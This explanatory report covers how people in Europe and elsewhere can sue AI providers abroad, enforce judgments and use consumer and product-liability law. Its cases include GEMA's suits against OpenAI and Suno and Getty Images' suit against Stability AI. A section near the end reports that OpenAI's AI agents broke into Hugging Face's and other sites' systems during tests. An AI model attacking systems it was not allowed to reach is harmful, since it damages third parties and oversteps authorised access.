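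The claimant can usually sue where the harm happened. If the defendant is based in another EU country, EU law limits which courts can hear the case. For most claims against companies outside the EU, each member state applies its own rules, which can be broader. German courts, for instance, can hear a claim against a non-EU company that merely has property in Germany, if the dispute has some connection with the country. An American provider can therefore be easier to sue in Germany than a French one.

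### Three copyright cases

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT repeated them in response to simple prompts. It ruled that GEMA was entitled to an injunction, information and damages. Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* explains that providers must prevent further infringements, which could mean filtering answers or retraining models. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

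In London, by contrast, the photo agency Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI, although the provider was British. Getty accused the company of training an image generator on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. It dropped the training claim during the trial because it couldn't show that any training had taken place in Britain, and British copyright law doesn't cover copying done abroad. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model itself was an infringing copy, though Getty won a small part of its trademark claim. Getty took the copyright ruling to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

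In 2011 Britain's Supreme Court held that English courts can decide whether a defendant based in England has infringed American copyright. Because Stability is British, Getty could have asked the London court to apply American law to training in America, but it sued Stability in the United States instead.

The Munich court went further in GEMA's second case, against the American music generator Suno. Suno admitted copying the songs from YouTube, and it trained its models in the United States. On 31 July 2026 the court accepted jurisdiction over that training too. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls this the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can create liability for copyright infringement in Germany.

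The court applied German law to the service in Germany and American law to the training, according to Pinsent Masons. It therefore had to decide whether the training was "fair use", the American exception that AI companies usually rely on. It held that it wasn't, because Suno's outputs were very similar to the originals and competed with them. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, says that the court needed 30 pages to explain the American doctrine, and that the Munich judges contradicted the London court on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

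The Suno ruling is less useful to other claimants than it looks. The court relied on a German statute that gives collecting societies a special right to sue over related infringements abroad, so a songwriter or record label suing alone couldn't use it. GEMA probably couldn't have used it against Mistral either, because a member state can't apply its own jurisdiction rules to a company based elsewhere in the EU. The judgment isn't final.

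If the EU's Court of Justice decides that an AI model's answers can infringe copyright, it will matter less where the provider trained the model. The court is considering a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google's Irish company over Gemini. One of the court's advisers has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges don't have to follow this advice.

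### Delivering the papers and finding the evidence

A lawsuit starts when the claimant formally delivers the papers to the defendant, a step called service. Within the EU, registered post can be enough. Between Germany and the United States or China, service normally follows the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty under which each country has an authority that delivers foreign court papers. This usually takes weeks in the United States. China doesn't accept service by post, and its justice ministry can take many months. The treaty lets countries allow their judges to go ahead with a case without proof of delivery after six months.

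A local subsidiary removes this problem if it is the right defendant, and sometimes even if it isn't. In 1988 the US Supreme Court let a claimant serve the German carmaker Volkswagen through its American subsidiary, without using the treaty. Even then, a court abroad may later refuse to enforce a judgment if the defendant didn't get proper notice.

Gathering evidence is the one stage where a claimant is often better off facing an American defendant than a European one, because American courts order much wider disclosure. American law also lets a federal court order a company in its district to produce evidence for a lawsuit abroad. A German musician suing a San Francisco AI company in Germany could ask a federal judge in California to order the company to produce its training records. The judge can refuse, and often narrows the request. China offers nothing similar, and its data law may hinder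 efforts to obtain evidence there.

GEMA didn't need internal documents to prove that lyrics had been copied, because it could type prompts into the product and show the judges the output. That method wouldn't work for someone who wants to prove that a company ignored its own safety tests.

### Collecting the money

A judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others without a new lawsuit, whatever the defendant's nationality. If a Munich court awards damages against OpenAI's Dublin company, the claimant can collect in Ireland. If the award is against the American parent, the claimant can seek to collect from anything the parent owns in the EU, possibly including its shares in European subsidiaries.

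Outside the EU, the main treaty is HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), which the Hague Conference on Private International Law drew up. It requires courts to enforce each other's civil judgments without reopening the merits. According to HCCH's list of members and its later notices, it applies in 32 countries:

- every EU country except Denmark, and Ukraine, since September 2023
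- Uruguay, since October 2024
- the United Kingdom, since July 2025
- Albania and Montenegro, since March 2026
- Andorra, since June 2026

Kosovo ratified the 2019 Judgments Convention on 30 November 2026, according to HCCH's *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions* (2026), and the convention should take effect there in about a year. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has done neither. The convention therefore doesn't help a European claimant collect in those two countries, where most of the leading providers are based.

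Even if they joined, the treaty wouldn't help much. It excludes judgments on intellectual property, privacy and defamation, which probably account for most lawsuits against AI companies by people who have no contract with them. For other harm outside a contract, the treaty usually covers only death, injury and damage to physical property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. A provider that built and ran its model in California would argue that it acted there. Courts can also refuse to enforce punitive damages.

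The 2019 Hague treaty is more useful for contracts, because it covers a judgment from the country where the provider had to perform, if the provider's business had a real connection with that country. A 2005 Hague treaty covers judgments from a court that both sides had chosen as the only one to hear their disputes. HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025) explains that the 2019 treaty fills gaps for English judgments in disputes where the parties had made no such choice. The 2019 treaty applies only to lawsuits that started after both countries had joined.

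In the United States, courts in most states, including California, will enforce a foreign money judgment under state law if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction and gave the defendant a fair hearing. Collecting the money can still take a long time. In 2012 a French court awarded €2 million against a San Francisco publisher over photographs of Picasso's works. Ten years later a federal appeals court rejected his argument that enforcing the award would violate American public policy because fair use would have protected him under American law. AI companies will probably make the same argument, and it may be stronger if American courts decide that training is fair use.

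California's statute on foreign judgments covers only money judgments. The Munich court also ordered Suno to stop copying GEMA's songs in the United States for training, and an American judge has no duty to enforce that order. A German court can fine Suno for disobeying, but the fine goes to the state, so American courts would probably refuse to collect it. The ruling's ban on offering the model in Germany is the more practical threat to Suno.

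Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or if they find that the other country would do the same for a Chinese judgment. They can refuse on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest. A court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in 2017, and others have followed, but there are still few such cases. A claim against one of China's best-known AI companies would be more sensitive than an ordinary debt.

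### What the consumer terms change

Most chatbot users have accepted terms that specify which law governs disputes and which court hears them. Companies write these clauses for their own convenience, but EU consumer law overrides much of them.

| Provider | Law and courts under its terms | Where an Italian consumer would collect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American version: Californian law and mostly compulsory arbitration. Europeans get a separate version, with the Dublin company and without compulsory arbitration | Ireland, under EU rules |
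| DeepSeek | In the 2025 version, the law of mainland China and the courts where its Hangzhou company is registered | China, unless it has assets in the EU |
| Mistral | French law, and French courts by default | France, under EU rules |

If a company directs its business at a consumer's country, the consumer can sue there, even if the company is outside the EU. A clause agreed before the dispute that names another court can't take this right away. The contract can choose a foreign law, but the consumer keeps the mandatory protections of their home country's law. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that a clause choosing a foreign law can be unfair if it gives consumers the impression that only that law applies. Courts also rarely uphold clauses that force consumers into arbitration.

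All this weakens Mistral's French clause as well as DeepSeek's Chinese one. An Italian can sue either company in Italy if it directs its chatbot at Italians. Having a website that Italians can open is not enough. Both companies have denied targeting Italy, but DeepSeek's denial is harder to defend now that it has agreed to translate its terms into Italian.

The consumer could therefore win against DeepSeek in an Italian court fairly easily but never collect any money. Hiring a Chinese lawyer wouldn't be worth it for a dispute over a monthly subscription.

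### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU partly addresses this problem by giving victims someone closer to sue. Its product liability rules let people claim for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantially updated product can count as new.

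Victims can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and loss of data that they didn't use for work. Businesses can't claim, and the rules don't cover privacy breaches, discrimination or purely financial losses. A provider can't exclude this liability in its terms. If it refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

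If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If neither exists, the victim can sue a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or ships the goods. A distributor is liable if it can't name either its own supplier or someone in the EU responsible for the product within a month of the victim's request. The same can apply to an online marketplace that leads consumers to believe it is the seller.

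The EU wrote this list for physical goods. The directive counts software as a product even if people use it over the internet, but companies don't ship or store a chatbot as they would physical goods. OpenAI's Dublin company is the easiest case because it offers ChatGPT to Europeans. It could well count as the importer, or as the maker if it sells the product under its own name.

A claim over harm from DeepSeek is harder. An app store might count as the distributor, but that wouldn't help someone who used the website. The representative that the AI Act requires may fit the directive's definition of one, which covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to act for the maker on specified tasks. But that mandate is for the underlying model, not the chatbot the victim used, and no court has decided whether this is enough. If it is, firms that represent foreign providers will want much higher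 fees or good insurance.

The directive excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. But if a Dutch company builds an open-weight DeepSeek model into a medical app, someone harmed by the app can sue the Dutch company as the app's maker.

Providers will also argue that bad advice isn't a defective product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the printed newspaper wasn't defective, because the advice was a service separate from the paper. The new directive also says that information is not a product. Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice has a better argument than the reader did, because the advice came from software, which is a product, but courts will have to decide whether that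 is enough.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face, the best-known victim of an AI provider in 2026, appears not to have sued. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, it asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then told CNN that the company didn't want to take legal action. He said that it had about 200 people and lacked the legal resources or the will (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*).

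None of the obstacles that foreign claimants face would apply here, because both companies are American and a Californian court could order OpenAI to hand over the records. But Hugging Face has a business reason to stay friendly, since OpenAI is a partner. The cost of suing and the wish to keep a business relationship probably stop more claims than jurisdiction does.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in Hugging Face's place, filing a case in California on 29 September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). It argues that OpenAI broke the state's laws on computer access and unfair competition, and that the attack forced the non-profit to divert its own staff and resources. It is seeking an injunction. OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents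 hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI won't be able to escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, because a Californian law passed in 2025 rules out that defence.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. It wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has.

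The state's complaint suggests that being in the same country as a provider doesn't guarantee answers. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. He can now ask a judge to order more, which a foreign regulator couldn't easily do. But Hugging Face is unlikely to collect anything from either lawsuit.

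The complaint also lists victims abroad, including the German site DseWiki and Australian government websites. These victims could sue OpenAI in their own countries or in California. California would give them wider access to documents, and they wouldn't have to enforce the judgment anywhere else. An American judge can dismiss a foreigner's case if another country's courts are clearly more suitable, but OpenAI would struggle to argue this about tests it ran itself.

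### Customers cut off in June 2026

Business customers usually can't rely on consumer law and are mostly bound by the contract they signed. This mattered on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to comply with a US government order. The only known customer lawsuit challenged the order.

Providers' standard business terms usually let them suspend a service if the law forbids providing it. They also tend to exclude lost profits and cap other claims at about a year's fees. Courts mostly enforce such terms between businesses, although German law, where it applies, is stricter about standard terms. A customer who had paid in advance could reasonably ask for a refund for the weeks without service, but would find it much harder to get compensation for lost business.

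Even without such a clause, a government order normally excuses a company from performing. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, an order that makes performance impracticable excuses the company unless it was at fault or had accepted the risk. English, French and German law have similar rules. The company usually doesn't have to prove that the order was valid if it obeyed in good faith.

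American customers therefore have a better argument than foreign ones, because the order didn't bar Anthropic from serving them. A Canadian case, decided on appeal in London in 1935, shows how a customer might use this. A fishing company ran five trawlers, one of them hired, but got licences for only three. It left the hired boat without a licence and refused to pay for it, arguing that the boat couldn't legally fish. The judges made the company pay because it had chosen which boat to leave out.

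An American customer could similarly argue that Anthropic chose to run a service that couldn't check nationality. Anthropic would reply that no provider had ever needed to, and that the order took effect at once and threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic would probably win, especially if its contract allowed suspension. The losses were probably small, since Fable had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's other models kept working.

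European customers who have a contract with a provider's European subsidiary might have a stronger case than other foreign customers. After the American government banned exports for a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company refused to deliver equipment that a French customer had ordered. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, holding that the United States had no right to regulate a Dutch company's sales in this way. An AI provider's subsidiary could argue that it doesn't hold the model and so can't supply it once the parent withdraws access. That argument would be weaker if the model was already running on the subsidiary's own servers in Europe.

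If the French government ordered a shutdown, a French customer of Mistral would be no better off, because Mistral could rely on much the same excuse. Choosing a domestic provider changes which government could give the order but doesn't make compensation more likely.

Business customers can ask for an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to private arbitrators and makes it easier to collect abroad. More than 170 countries, including the United States, China and every EU member, have joined a 1958 treaty that requires their courts to enforce arbitrators' awards, with limited exceptions. A German company that buys a service from Alibaba or DeepSeek would do better with such a clause than with the right to sue in Frankfurt. A company that only downloads a model's weights under a free licence has little chance of getting an arbitration clause and has no payments to withhold.
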